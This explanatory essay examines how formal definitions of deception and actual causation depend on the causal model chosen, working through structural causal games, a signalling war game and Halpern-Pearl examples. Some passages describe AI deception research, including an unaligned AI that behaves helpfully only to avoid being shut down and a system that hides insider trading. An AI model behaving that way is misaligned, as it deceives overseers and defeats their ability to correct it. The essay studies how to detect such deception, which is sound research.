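# How verdicts of deception and intent depend on the causal model chosen

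## What the formal definitions say and where the modeller chooses

Formal definitions of deception are meant to specify exactly when one agent deceives another, so that a researcher can calculate whether it has happened. The agents may be people, firms, game-playing programs or language models (AI systems that produce text piece by piece). Several recent definitions use a causal model, a simplified mathematical description of how the parts of a situation affect one another. Someone must first decide what to include in that model. Can the same system be deceptive under one correct model and honest under another?

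*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a system that flips two coins. The first determines whether the system will trade on insider information, and the second whether it will admit this to the user. One time in four, it trades and does not admit it. A record of only the trade and the report looks like a case of deceit. An equally accurate record that includes the coins shows that the second flip does not depend on the first, or on what the user will end up believing, so nothing in the system picks the false report because it misleads.

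Shkolnikov, an independent researcher, then tried something similar with two language models. A random selector with no access to the truth chose between a true and a false answer for each model. It chose the false answer about 53% of the time, although the models ranked the true answer higher in most tested cases. Whether those false answers count against the models depends on whether the description includes the ranking or only the selected answer.

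### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and equations that give the value of one variable in terms of others. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) uses a forest fire as an example. The variables are lightning (L), an arsonist's lit match (M) and the fire (F), and each is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If either lightning or a match is enough to start a fire, the equation is F = max(L, M). If a fire needs both, it is F = min(L, M). As with an assignment in a computer program, the right-hand side determines the left-hand side and never the reverse, so a fire that starts some other way does not make lightning strike.

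Every model leaves some factors unexplained, and background variables represent them. In the forest-fire model, these factors include the presence of oxygen and dry wood, and the reasons the arsonist drops the match or lightning strikes. This model needs only one background variable, with one value for each of the four combinations of lightning and match. A setting assigns a value to every background variable. If the equations are not circular, the setting determines the value of every other variable in the model.

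An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding that variable's usual equation and leaving the other equations unchanged. For example, say lightning strikes (L = 1) and an arsonist drops a match (M = 1), and F = 1 means the forest burns. If an intervention sets M to 0, the forest still burns under the equation F = max(L, M), but not under F = min(L, M). Interventions also give the equations their direction, because lowering the air pressure lowers a barometer's reading, but moving the needle doesn't change the air pressure.

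Halpern and Hitchcock regard the equations as objective. Once the modeller has picked the variables, the world determines which equations are correct, and in principle anyone can check them by experiment. They regard the choice of variables as subjective to some extent and see no need for a single right set. Their example is a serious traffic accident. A traffic engineer might blame the design of the road, an educator the driver's poor training, a sociologist the pub near the highway and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up. With suitable variables, a causal model can accommodate each of these answers. Some models are still better than others, and a lawyer who argues in court that faulty brakes caused the accident has to be able to justify the model behind the argument.

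### Adding agents to the model

Nothing in the forest-fire model chooses anything. Deception needs agents who have something to gain, and for this Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about causality in games*, introduced the structural causal game. This is a causal model whose variables fall into three groups:

- Chance variables describe the environment and have equations as before.
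- Decision variables belong to particular agents and have no equation until the agent chooses one.
- Payoff variables also belong to particular agents, each of whom tries to make the expected total of its own payoffs as large as possible.

Observation links run into each decision variable from whatever the agent can see when it decides. A missing link means the agent does not have that information. In the running example of Hammond and colleagues, a worker who is either hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university, and a firm's automated hiring system then decides whether to offer a job. The worker observes their own temperament, but the hiring system observes only whether the worker went to university, so the model has no link from temperament to the hiring decision.

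A policy is a rule for how an agent's decision depends on its observations. Once every agent has a policy, the game turns into an ordinary causal model, and a setting again determines the value of every variable. To predict which policies the agents will choose, researchers often look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no agent could do better by changing its own policy alone. A game may have several equilibria. The job-market game, for example, has three kinds when half of all workers are hard-working, and the worker's average payoff ranges from 3.5 to 5 across them.

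In games, the effect of an intervention also depends on whether the agents know about it. If someone forces a worker to go to university without the firm's knowledge, the hiring system keeps its existing rule. If instead a lottery hands out university places at random and the firm knows this, a degree is no longer evidence of temperament, and the system's best rule is to offer everyone a job. Hammond and colleagues call the lottery a pre-policy intervention, because the agents learn of it before they settle on their policies. The tests for belief and intention described below use interventions of this kind, since they depend on what an agent would do if it knew that something about its situation were different.

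The framework assumes that all the agents know the game's parameters, which is a strong assumption when one player is a person and the other a machine. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (2025) extends multi-agent influence diagrams, on which structural causal games build, to agents who disagree about the structure of the game or about one another's beliefs. In one of its cases, an AI agent is wrong about both the game it is playing and what the human believes.

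### Belief, intention and deception

*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) starts from the philosopher Thomas Carson's definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true. Applying this definition to AI systems seems to require a view on whether machines have beliefs and intentions, which is contentious. The paper avoids the dispute by defining both in terms of behaviour.

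An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it known the proposition to be false. A proposition here is a statement about the values of variables, such as "the signaller is strong". Philosophers usually call this attitude acceptance and distinguish it from belief proper. The second condition lets an observer infer the belief from the agent's behaviour, because an agent that would act the same way whether it knew the proposition to be true or false gives no evidence of which it believes.

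An agent intends to influence a variable if influencing it was the reason for the agent's decision, meaning that the agent would have decided differently had the effect already been achieved. A person who opens an umbrella to stay dry, for example, would leave it closed under a roof. This separates the effects an agent aims for from side effects. The exact definition must also specify which alternatives the agent compares and in which settings.

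With these two notions in place, a signaller S deceives a target T about a proposition if three conditions hold:

1. S intends to bring about T's decision.
2. T believes the proposition, and the proposition is false.
3. S does not believe the proposition.

The first condition excludes accidents. In an example from Ward and colleagues, a submarine crew honestly reports the location of a minefield to another crew, which receives a garbled message and draws the wrong conclusion. The first crew wanted to influence the other's decision but did not intend the false belief, so this is not deception. The third condition excludes honest mistakes, such as a tennis umpire's sincere but wrong call.

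A year earlier, the same three researchers had used the same framework to define deception without belief or intention. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) describes an AI system that is equally likely to be aligned with human preferences or not. An unaligned system loses 1 by helping people, but it gains 10 if the human leaves it running and loses 10 if the human shuts it down. At equilibrium it therefore always helps, and the human never shuts it down. The paper attributes an incentive to deceive to the unaligned system on three grounds: it has an incentive to influence the human's decision, that incentive disappears if the human can see which type the system is, and the human would then behave differently. This definition also covers a system that misleads a person as a side effect of pursuing accurate predictions, which a definition that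 requires intention would normally leave out. No definition of deception is universally accepted, as the paper notes.

### The war game

The main worked example for the 2023 definition is a small war game adapted from the economics literature on signalling games. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. It observes its own type and then either defends or retreats. The target sees this action but not the type, then decides whether to attack.

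The target gets 1 if it attacks a weak signaller or leaves a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The signaller gets 2 if the target does not attack. It gets a further 1 for doing what its type prefers, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak.

| Signaller's type and action | Target does not attack | Target attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, defends | 3 | 1 |
| Strong, retreats | 2 | 0 |
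| Weak, defends | 2 | 0 |
| Weak, retreats | 3 | 1 |

At the equilibrium that Ward and colleagues examine, the signaller always defends and the target attacks if and only if the signaller retreats. Neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. A strong signaller gets 3 by defending and would get 0 by retreating, while a weak one gets 2 by defending and would get 1 by retreating, since the target would then attack. The target only sees signallers who defend. Nine in ten of them are strong, so holding back earns it 0.9 on average, whereas attacking would earn 0.1.

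The game has another equilibrium, in which both types retreat and the target attacks only those who defend. The definition therefore applies to a game together with the policies the agents are playing. The check that follows is for the equilibrium in which both types defend, and the proposition is that the signaller is strong.

To assess intention, *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) compares always defending with the honest policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak. Against the target's actual policy, always defending earns the signaller 2.9 on average and the honest policy earns 2.8. If the target would not attack whatever happened, and the signaller knew this, a weak signaller would get 3 by retreating and 2 by defending. The honest policy would then earn 3 on average, while always defending would still earn 2.9. Because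 making the non-attack certain removes the signaller's reason to prefer always defending, the signaller intends the non-attack, and the first condition holds.

The second condition concerns the target's belief. The test for it adds an observation link that tells the target whether the signaller is strong. With this link, the target would attack weak signallers and leave strong ones alone. In the actual game it attacks nobody, which is how it would act if it knew the signaller was strong, but not if it knew the signaller was weak. So it believes that the signaller is strong, and this belief is false when the signaller is weak.

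This is belief only in a weak sense. Both types defend, so the target learns nothing from seeing a defence and should still put the probability that the signaller is strong at 0.9, its prior. The signaller has hidden a fact more than it has created a false belief. The condition also does not specify what caused the belief, so the link to the signaller's conduct has to come from another part of the example, which is that the target would have attacked if a weak signaller had retreated.

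The remaining condition, the third, concerns the signaller's own belief. A signaller who always defends does not respond to whether it is strong, so it fails the second half of the definition of belief. It therefore does not believe that it is strong, and the condition holds. This reasoning is slightly odd, because it applies equally to a strong signaller, who has observed its own strength and still does not "believe" in it in this sense. Sahbane and colleagues write that the signaller does not believe that it is weak, where the definition needs "strong". The slip does not affect the result here, because the signaller's behaviour responds to neither proposition.

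All three conditions hold when the signaller is weak, which happens in one play in ten. When the signaller is strong, the target's belief is true, so there is no deception.

### What the modeller has to supply

Sahbane and colleagues turned the check into an algorithm. For every setting of the game, it determines whether the signaller intends the target's decision, what each agent believes and whether the proposition is true. It reports deception if all the conditions hold in at least one setting. This exhaustive search makes the result correct for the game supplied, but it might become impractical for larger games. The user has to provide the game, the policies, a reference policy for comparison, the two agents and the proposition. The algorithm cannot detect whether the game misdescribes the situation.

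This is a general problem with the approach. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, observe that modellers often simply assume a causal model without much justification, and that errors in the model can lead to errors in the safety analysis that rests on it. The definitions above leave at least eight things for the modeller to choose:

- The war game has five variables (a type, two decisions and two payoffs), and a modeller could add others, such as a scout's report on the signaller's forces.
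- The type has two values, strong and weak, where a finer model would allow degrees of strength.
- Whatever makes a signaller strong or weak stays in the background and enters the game only as a probability of 0.9.
- The signaller observes the type and the target does not, which the modeller expresses by drawing one observation link and leaving out another.
- Someone has to say which variables are decisions and whose they are, and this can be hard: for Kenton and colleagues, a thermostat is an agent only if one includes the process that created it.
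- The payoffs make escaping attack worth twice as much as acting according to type, and for a real system someone would have to measure or assume such numbers.
- The test for intention compares the signaller's policy with an alternative, and the modeller picks the alternative.
- The model can represent the world as the agent sees it or as it actually is, two uses that Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, distinguish.

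Even with all of these settled, beliefs and intentions may not be identifiable from behaviour, as Ward and colleagues themselves point out. In a variant of the war game, a second signaller gains 1 for defending whatever its type and is otherwise like the first, so it too always defends. But it would still defend if it knew that the target would not attack, since a weak signaller of this kind would get 3 by defending and 2 by retreating. By the definition, it does not intend the non-attack, and so it does not deceive. The two signallers behave identically in ordinary play. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know their payoffs, or to let a weak signaller know that no attack is coming and see what it does.

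The second limitation they mention is that their definition treats belief as all or nothing, when a measure with degrees might be more precise. In the war game, the target counts as believing that the signaller is strong when the chance of this is 90%, but it would count as believing it just as much at 60%, because holding back would still do better on average than attacking.

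## How adding variables changes what counts as a cause

Deceiving someone involves causing them to hold a false belief, so a verdict of deception includes a verdict about what caused the belief, which also depends on the causal model. Two people can agree on the result of every possible experiment with some rocks and a bottle and still disagree about what broke the bottle, because one of them included a variable in their model that the other left out.

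### Why the but-for test fails

An actual cause is an event that caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion, as in "the faulty brakes caused yesterday's crash." The equations in a causal model are general, like the claim "faulty brakes cause crashes." For example, F = max(L, M) gives the value of fire (F) for every combination of lightning (L) and match (M), but not whether there was a fire or what started it. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore see nothing circular in using causal models to define actual causes.

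Under the but-for test, the simplest test of causation, an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The idea goes back at least to David Hume in 1748, and courts still use it. It fails when something else would have produced the outcome anyway. Suppose both lightning and a match occur in the forest-fire model where either is enough. The forest would still have burned if only one of them had occurred, so neither counts as a cause under the test.

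In a harder example from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim is just as good, so his rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers. Yet people generally agree that Suzy's throw broke the bottle and Billy's did not.

One possible repair is to test for dependence under changed circumstances. If we suppose that there was no match, the fire depends on the lightning. But if we suppose that Suzy did not throw, the bottle's breaking depends on Billy's throw, which would wrongly count as a cause. A definition must therefore limit what we may suppose.

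### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The computer scientists Halpern and Pearl proposed such a limit in *Causes and Explanations*. Their definition has versions from 2001, 2005 and 2015, and the one described here is from 2005.

The definition divides the variables in the model, apart from the background variables, into two groups. Path variables include the candidate cause, the outcome and whatever carries the influence between them. The rest are side variables. A contingency is a choice of values for the side variables, which can differ from their actual values. In a given model and setting, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets four conditions:

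1. Occurrence (AC1): the event and the outcome both happened.
2. Necessity (AC2a): for some division of the variables and some contingency, changing the event would have prevented the outcome.
3. Sufficiency (AC2b): if the event happens as it actually did, so does the outcome, even if only some of the side variables take their contingency values, and even if some of the path variables go back to their actual values.
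4. Minimality (AC3): no smaller part of the event meets the other conditions by itself.

Let X be the candidate cause with actual value x, W the side variables, and Z the path variables with actual values z. Necessity requires that there be values x′ and w such that setting X to x′ and W to w makes the outcome false. Sufficiency requires that setting X to x, W′ to w and Z′ to z makes the outcome true for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z. Minimality excludes irrelevant additions to a cause. Without it, if dropping a match caused the fire, then dropping a match and sneezing would also count as a cause.

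Sufficiency refers to "some of the side variables" because of an example by Hopkins and Pearl. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B fires it, or if C shoots him. In fact, A loads the gun, B does not fire, and C shoots. Under the 2001 version, A's loading the gun is a cause of the death, because if B had fired and C had not shot, the prisoner would have died only if A had loaded the gun. The 2005 version also requires checking the case where C does not shoot and B, as actually happened, does not fire. The prisoner then survives, so A's action is not a cause.

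Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, showed that adding a variable for whether B fires a loaded gun gives the same answer under the 2001 wording. He proved that suitable extra variables always exist in such cases, although they may not be natural. A modeller can therefore sometimes add variables instead of changing the definition.

### Suzy and Billy, step by step

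The simplest model of the story has three variables: ST (Suzy throws), BT (Billy throws) and BS (the bottle shatters). Each is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The equation is BS = max(ST, BT), and in the actual setting both children throw.

Suzy's throw is a cause, as shown by taking BT as the side variable and BT = 0 as the contingency. Occurrence holds because ST = 1 and BS = 1. Necessity holds because if ST and BT are both 0, then BS = 0. Sufficiency holds because if ST = 1, then BS = 1 whether BT is 0 or 1. Minimality holds because the candidate is a single event.

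The same argument applies to Billy's throw, so both throws are causes in this model, which is the forest-fire model with different labels. Its variables cannot distinguish Hall's story from one in which both rocks hit the bottle at the same moment, where it would be reasonable to call both throws causes.

Halpern and Pearl therefore add two variables, SH (Suzy's rock hits the bottle) and BH (Billy's rock hits the intact bottle). The equations become:

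- SH = ST
- BH = min(BT, 1 − SH), so Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock does not hit
- BS = max(SH, BH)

The contingency for testing Suzy is again that Billy does not throw, and the contingency for testing Billy is that Suzy does not throw.

| Case | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Necessity, for either throw: nobody throws | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
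| Sufficiency, for Suzy: only Suzy throws | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sufficiency, for Billy: only Billy throws | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, with BH back at its actual value | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suzy's throw passes because her rock hits whenever ST = 1, and resetting SH or BH to its actual value doesn't change the outcome. Billy's throw fails in the last row because his rock did not actually hit the bottle, and if we hold that fact fixed while removing Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't shatter.

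No other contingency makes Billy's throw a cause. If BH is a side variable, the contingency fixes its value, and his throw can no longer affect the bottle. If BH is a path variable, the necessity condition requires SH = 0, since otherwise the bottle breaks whatever Billy does. But then setting BH back to 0 leaves nothing to break the bottle, so the sufficiency condition fails.

In a case like this, the model must contain a variable that would have had a different value if the other event had been the cause. Halpern and Pearl compare such a variable to evidence in court. To show that one gunman rather than another killed the victim, a prosecutor might point out that the bullet entered from the left.

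Halpern and Pearl raise the worry that SH and BH build the answer into the model. They reject one alternative, a bottle variable with separate values for "shattered by Suzy's rock" and "shattered by Billy's rock", because it "borders on cheating". They also admit that the shattering, not Suzy's hit, is really what stops Billy's rock from hitting an intact bottle. So they give another model, whose variables refer to times instead of to the owners of the rocks. In this model, the bottle is hit at a given time if someone throws then and it is not already broken, and it is broken if it was already broken or is hit at that time. Suzy's throw is still a cause and Billy's is not, which suggests that the verdict does not come from labeling the hits as Suzy's or Billy's.

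*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) allows a contingency to hold side variables only at their actual values. Sufficiency then follows automatically, so Halpern drops that condition. In the five-variable model, holding BH at 0 and removing Suzy's throw leaves the bottle intact, so her throw is a cause. No such contingency makes Billy's throw a cause. In the three-variable model, the two throws together are a cause, and each alone is only part of one. This version is stricter, but its verdicts still depend on the variables. In the forest-fire model, the lightning and the match are each only part of a cause, but each becomes a cause if a modeller adds variables for whether the lightning alone, the match alone or both together started the fire.

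### What the world settles and what the modeller chooses

Both models of the bottle are accurate. If we set who throws and let the equations determine the other variables, the bottle shatters in the same cases in both models. No experiment involving only the throws and the bottle could therefore show that three is the wrong number of variables. This illustrates Halpern and Hitchcock's distinction between objective equations and a partly subjective choice of variables.

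Halpern and Pearl conclude that judgements of actual causation are partly subjective, even if causation in general is not. They contrast this with a common view in philosophy, that causation is something to analyse the way a chemist analyses a molecule. They call dependence on a model "a feature of our model, not a bug", because it focuses the argument on which model better represents what we care about.

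Hall objects that some verdicts are "plainly silly", and that adding "relative to a model" does not make them less silly. Halpern retells Hall's example as an opinion poll. Alice reports that Betty prefers the Democrats, David reports the same about Edward, and an official records both preferences. David's report did not cause the record about Betty. But it counts as a cause if a modeller replaces the variable for Alice's report with one for whether the two reports agree, and treats agreement as unaffected by David's report, because changing David's report then changes the record about Betty. Halpern replies that this is the right verdict for a different story, in which an informant knows only that Betty and Edward have the same preference.

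The objective part of the theory helps here, because an experiment could show that the second model has the wrong equations for the original story. In that story, if David had reported something else, the reports would no longer have agreed and the record about Betty would have stayed the same.

The forest fire with both lightning and a match is harder to settle. A modeller can add a variable that is 1 if there is a match but no lightning, and have the fire start if there is lightning or this variable is 1. Halpern shows that the lightning is then the only cause under all three versions of the definition. By the same reasoning, if the modeller instead adds a variable for lightning without a match, the match is the only cause. Whether an arsonist's match counts as a cause therefore depends on which variable is added, though neither addition changes the result of any experiment on the lightning,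 the match and the fire. Halpern considers this dependence on the model a strength, because the added variable shows which difference the modeller cares about.

Even the way a rule is described can change what counts as a cause. In an example by Brad Weslake that Halpern discusses, a lamp has three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1, and it lights if at least two switches are in the same position. Equivalently, it lights if at least one position has no switch in it. Switch A is at 1 and the others are at −1. Under the first description A seems irrelevant, while under the second it helped by leaving position 0 empty. A's position is not a cause if the modeller adds variables that show which position has two switches, but it is a cause if the added variables show which position is empty.

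The two enlarged models of the lamp give different results only when someone intervenes on the new variables. Halpern holds that adding a variable commits the modeller to being able to intervene on it, but he also allows that these variables may have no physical counterpart. If they have none, it is hard to see how facts about the world could determine which equations are correct. The distinction between objective equations and subjectively chosen variables is then less clear than it first appears.

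### Normality

Some odd verdicts have another source. An assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the coffee, and the victim drinks it and survives. The victim survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, so the equation for survival has the same form as those for the forest fire and the three-variable bottle. By the 2005 definition, the antidote is a cause of the victim's survival, because the victim would have needed it if there had been poison. Most people disagree. Since the equations have the same form, no definition based on equations alone can treat the antidote differently from the lightning.

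*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) deals with such cases by combining the definition with a theory of what is normal. A world is an assignment of values to all the variables except the background ones, and the modeller specifies which worlds are at least as normal as others. Necessity then also requires that the world in which the event changes and the contingency holds be at least as normal as the actual world. This reflects an observation by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller that people imagining how an outcome might have been avoided tend to change its exceptional features rather than its routine ones. If a world with poisoned coffee is less normal than the actual world, the contingency that made the antidote a cause is no longer allowed.

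Halpern and Hitchcock illustrate the normality ordering with ranks, where a higher rank means less normal. Coffee with neither poison nor antidote has rank 0, coffee with one of them has rank 1, and coffee with both has rank 2. They say this ranking removes the antidote as a cause, but it still allows the contingency that would make it one. The actual coffee contains only antidote, the contingency requires coffee with only poison, and both have rank 1. To rule out the antidote as a cause, the modeller has to rank poison as less normal than antidote.

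Another solution is to add a variable for whether the antidote neutralises any poison. The model then has the same structure as the five-variable bottle model, and the antidote is not a cause.

Normality can also limit the causes that extra variables bring in. Suppose a doctor forgets to treat a patient, who stays ill, and any of the hospital's 99 other doctors could have treated the patient. By the 2005 definition, their failure to do so is also a cause of the illness if the model has variables for them, but not if it leaves them out. With a normality ordering, the modeller can include all the doctors and still count only the assigned doctor's omission as a cause. This is because treatment by the assigned doctor is more normal than no treatment, while treatment by an unassigned doctor is less normal.

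This gives the modeller even more freedom. As Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge, anyone can now make a causal claim false by ranking the actual world as more normal than every alternative that would support the claim. They reply that psychology gives some guidance about what counts as normal. In one experiment they cite, a department allowed administrative assistants, but not professors, to take pens, and people were more likely to name a professor's taking a pen as a cause than an assistant's. Frequency, morality and the proper working of organs or machines have similar effects. But these findings describe how people judge causes, and leave open whether a formal verdict should follow those judgments.

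### Whether the verdict ever settles

If a verdict can change when someone adds two variables, it might change again when someone adds more. Halpern and Hitchcock asked whether verdicts eventually stop changing as a model grows, but left the question open. They argued that if verdicts do stop changing, that is a strong reason to accept a model that is large enough. If verdicts keep changing, a lawyer could reasonably object to whichever model the other side had chosen.

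In 2014, Halpern took up the question by first excluding additions that change the story, such as a new route by which Billy's throw breaks the bottle without his rock hitting it. An extension of a model is conservative if it keeps the same background variables and all the old variables, and if each old variable still takes the same value in every setting of the background variables, however the other old variables are fixed. Every intervention on the old variables therefore has the same effects on them as before. The five-variable model of the bottle is a conservative extension of the three-variable one.

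Even with this restriction, the verdict can alternate forever as variables are added. Halpern's construction starts with two events, A and B, that both happen and do not affect each other, so A is not a cause of B. He then adds variables one at a time. Each new X is 1 in the actual setting, and each new Y copies the matching X. The table shows the first four models in the actual setting.

| Model | New variable | B is 0 only if | Is A = 1 a cause of B = 1? |
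|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | none | never | no |
| M1 | X1 | A = 0 and X1 = 0 | yes |
| M2 | Y1, a copy of X1 | A = 0 and X1 = Y1 = 0, or A = 1 and X1 ≠ Y1 | no |
| M3 | X2 | as in M2, or A = 0 and X2 = 0 | yes |

In M1, X1 stays at 1 unless someone intervenes on it, so changing A alone still has no effect on B. But the definition now allows the contingency X1 = 0. In that contingency, B happens if and only if A does, so A is a cause of B.

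In M2 this contingency no longer works. Sufficiency requires B to happen when A does, even if X1 is 0 and Y1 goes back to its actual value of 1. X1 and Y1 then differ, so B = 0 and the test fails. In M3 the contingency X2 = 0 makes A a cause again, and adding a copy of X2 would again stop A from being a cause.

Halpern notes that this works for any two events that both happen and do not affect each other. For any such pair, some larger model agrees with every experiment on the original variables but has one event causing the other. The verdict changes because the definition requires a suitable contingency to exist, and each new variable adds contingencies.

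Halpern finds this "disconcerting" but doubts that it matters much in practice. A child may think that throwing a rock is enough to break a bottle, and later learn that the rock has to hit it. After that, few discoveries are likely to matter, because we would probably have noticed any important feature already. This argument is plausible for bottles, but much less so for a large neural network, where nobody is familiar with most of the internal variables.

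He also proves that, under the 2005 definition with normality, a single event that is not a cause in the original model is not a cause in any conservative extension that meets two conditions. First, the extension must preserve which changes to the old variables lead to worlds at least as normal as the actual one. Second, it must be abnormal for a new variable to depart from its equation, so that no world in which one does is at least as normal as the actual world.

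The proof has two cases. If a contingency gives the new variables the values their equations would have produced anyway, the same test would have succeeded in the original model. If it forces one of them to a different value, the resulting world is too abnormal to count. In M1, for example, setting X1 to 0 departs from its equation, so A does not become a cause.

The verdict on a single event can still change from cause to non-cause, as with Billy's throw, but it cannot change back. If the assumptions hold, adding further detail to the model could therefore overturn a finding that a message caused someone's belief, but not a finding that it did not.

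For joint causes the result is weaker. Halpern showed in 2008 that, under the 2005 definition, two events can together be a cause when neither is one by itself. He gives an example in which two scanners record a vote. In the initial model, one scanner's record is by itself a cause of the candidate's victory, so the pair fails the minimality condition. Adding a variable makes the pair a cause, because neither record is now a cause alone. After another variable is added, the pair is no longer a cause. A set of events can thus become a joint cause and then stop being one as variables are added, but once it stops being a cause, it cannot become one again.

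The assumption about new variables is strong, as Halpern says. Causal reasoning normally relies on worlds that depart from the actual equations. To show that Suzy's throw was a cause, we imagined that neither child threw, although the actual setting makes both throw. If departures were abnormal for every variable, nothing would cause anything, because the actual world is the only one in which every variable follows its equation.

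For this reason the theorem makes the assumption only for variables that the modeller adds later. Halpern thinks this is often reasonable, since the things we leave out of a model usually behave as expected, which is why we did not notice them. But it makes the verdict depend on which variables the modeller started with. Someone who begins with M0 and then discovers X1 must treat X1 = 0 as abnormal, and will conclude that A did not cause B. Someone who had X1 in the model from the beginning may treat X1 = 0 as normal, and will then conclude from the same variables and equations that A did cause B.

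## Criteria for an apt causal model

An apt model is a causal model suitable for judging what caused what in a given case. Philosophers agree that it must at least be accurate, meaning it implies nothing false about the case. But an accurate model can still omit something important, so several authors have proposed further requirements. Halpern and Hitchcock justify their requirements by showing how a bad choice of variables leads to wrong, misleading or incomplete predictions about interventions.

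### Enough values

A variable needs enough values to express how other things depend on it. In an example by the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer, soldiers obey any order from a superior, and if two orders conflict, they obey the higher-ranking officer. A sergeant and a major both order them to march, and they march. If each officer's variable has only the values "orders a march" and "gives no order", the model cannot represent conflicting orders, so it cannot express the rule that the soldiers obey the major when orders conflict. Halpern and Hitchcock add a third value, for giving some other order.

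The number of values a variable needs depends on the rest of the model. Suppose a homeowner's front door is stuck and opens only if he gives it a solid push. A variable with two values, for a solid push or none, is enough to predict whether the door opens. But if any push also sets off an alarm, the variable needs a third value for an ordinary push, which sets off the alarm without opening the door. The requirement determines how to describe the push once the alarm is in the model, but not whether to include the alarm.

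### Values that exclude each other and leave no gaps

Two more requirements concern the values of a single variable. Exclusivity requires that no two values can hold at once, and exhaustivity requires that one always holds. In *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, the philosopher McDonald cites earlier work for both, including Blanchard and Schaffer's *Cause without Default* (2017), as well as James Woodward's *The Problem of Variable Choice* (2016) for exhaustivity.

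Without exclusivity, a model may rule out the interventions needed to find a cause. Suppose a model of the broken bottle uses one variable for whose rock hits it, Suzy's or Billy's. Both rocks could hit, or neither, but the model cannot represent a case where neither does. As Halpern and Hitchcock point out, the shattering therefore never depends on Suzy's throw in this model.

A puzzle about birth and death illustrates the need for exhaustivity. Jones dies suddenly just before his 80th birthday. If he had never been born, he would not have died, so a counterfactual theory of causation seems to count his birth as a cause of his death. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that an inquest would use a variable with two values, "dies shortly before 80" and "lives on". Neither value applies to someone who was never born, so a model that uses this variable cannot support the claim that Jones's birth caused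 his death.

McDonald argues that whether a variable meets either requirement depends on what we treat as possible. In one example, a switch controls two lamps. One piece of copper wire closes the first lamp's circuit when the switch is up and the second lamp's circuit when it is down. If we hold the wiring fixed, the lamps cannot both be on, and one variable should represent both lamps. If we allow that someone could add a second piece of wire, the lamps can both be on and need separate variables.

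In another example, a pigeon called Alice pecks only at scarlet things and lives in the yard of a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips. A variable with the values "scarlet" and "cyan" covers every chip she could find there, but not every colour a chip could be. McDonald uses the term "modal profile" for the range of possibilities that remain once we hold certain facts fixed. Here we call them background possibilities.

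### Distinct events

Saying "hello" loudly logically requires saying "hello", so if Martha does both, it would be odd to call one the cause of the other. The philosopher David Lewis therefore required causes and effects to be logically unrelated. Halpern and Hitchcock apply the same rule to variables, because no intervention could make Martha say "hello" loudly without saying "hello". McDonald's version also excludes relations of meaning, such as that between an apple's being red and its being crimson, and relations between a whole and its parts.

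This rule helps with the forest fire that had both lightning and a match. A modeller could make the lightning the only cause by adding a variable for a match without lightning. But that variable cannot be true if there is no match, so it is logically related to the old ones, and the rule excludes it unless it represents a separate event. Halpern's defence of such additions is hard to reconcile with the rule he had proposed with Hitchcock.

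The rule is less helpful with a train that an engineer switches onto the left-hand track. The two tracks rejoin before the station, and the train arrives on time. The rule excludes one model of this case but leaves two that disagree about whether throwing the switch caused the train to arrive. In a model with a variable for the switch but none for the tracks, it did not, because the train would have arrived either way. Adding one variable for the train being on the left track and another for its being on the right breaks the rule, since the train cannot be on both. Halpern and Hitchcock instead use variables for whether each track is blocked. By the 2005 definition, throwing the switch is then a cause, because if the right-hand track had been blocked, the train would have arrived only if the engineer had thrown the switch. A normality ordering can reverse this verdict again.

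### Separate variables for separate times

Halpern and Hitchcock adapt another example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. A careless camper plans a trip for the first weekend in June, but will cancel it if there is a forest fire in May. If he goes, he will leave a campfire unattended and start a forest fire.

With one variable for whether there is ever a fire, he goes camping if and only if there is no fire, and there is a fire if and only if he goes camping. These equations have no solution. A single variable with the values "no fire", "fire in May" and "fire in June" gives equations that have a solution but are still circular. They also imply that starting a fire in June would make him go camping at the beginning of June. Two variables, F1 for a fire in May and F2 for a fire in June, avoid these problems. With C for camping, the equations are C = 1 − F1 and F2 = C × (1 − F1), and only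 a fire in May affects his plans.

The modeller still has to choose how finely to divide time. A fire that starts on 31 May and burns into June makes F1 equal to 1, so the equations give F2 = 0, although the forest is burning in June. The modeller has to decide whether F2 stands for any fire in June or only for a new one.

### Possibilities worth taking seriously

*The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (Hitchcock 2001), which predates the paper with Halpern, gives three requirements for an appropriate model. The model's equations must not imply false claims about what would have happened, and the model must not represent dependence between events that are not distinct. Hitchcock calls these two requirements objective. The third is pragmatic, and says that the values of the variables should not represent possibilities we consider too remote.

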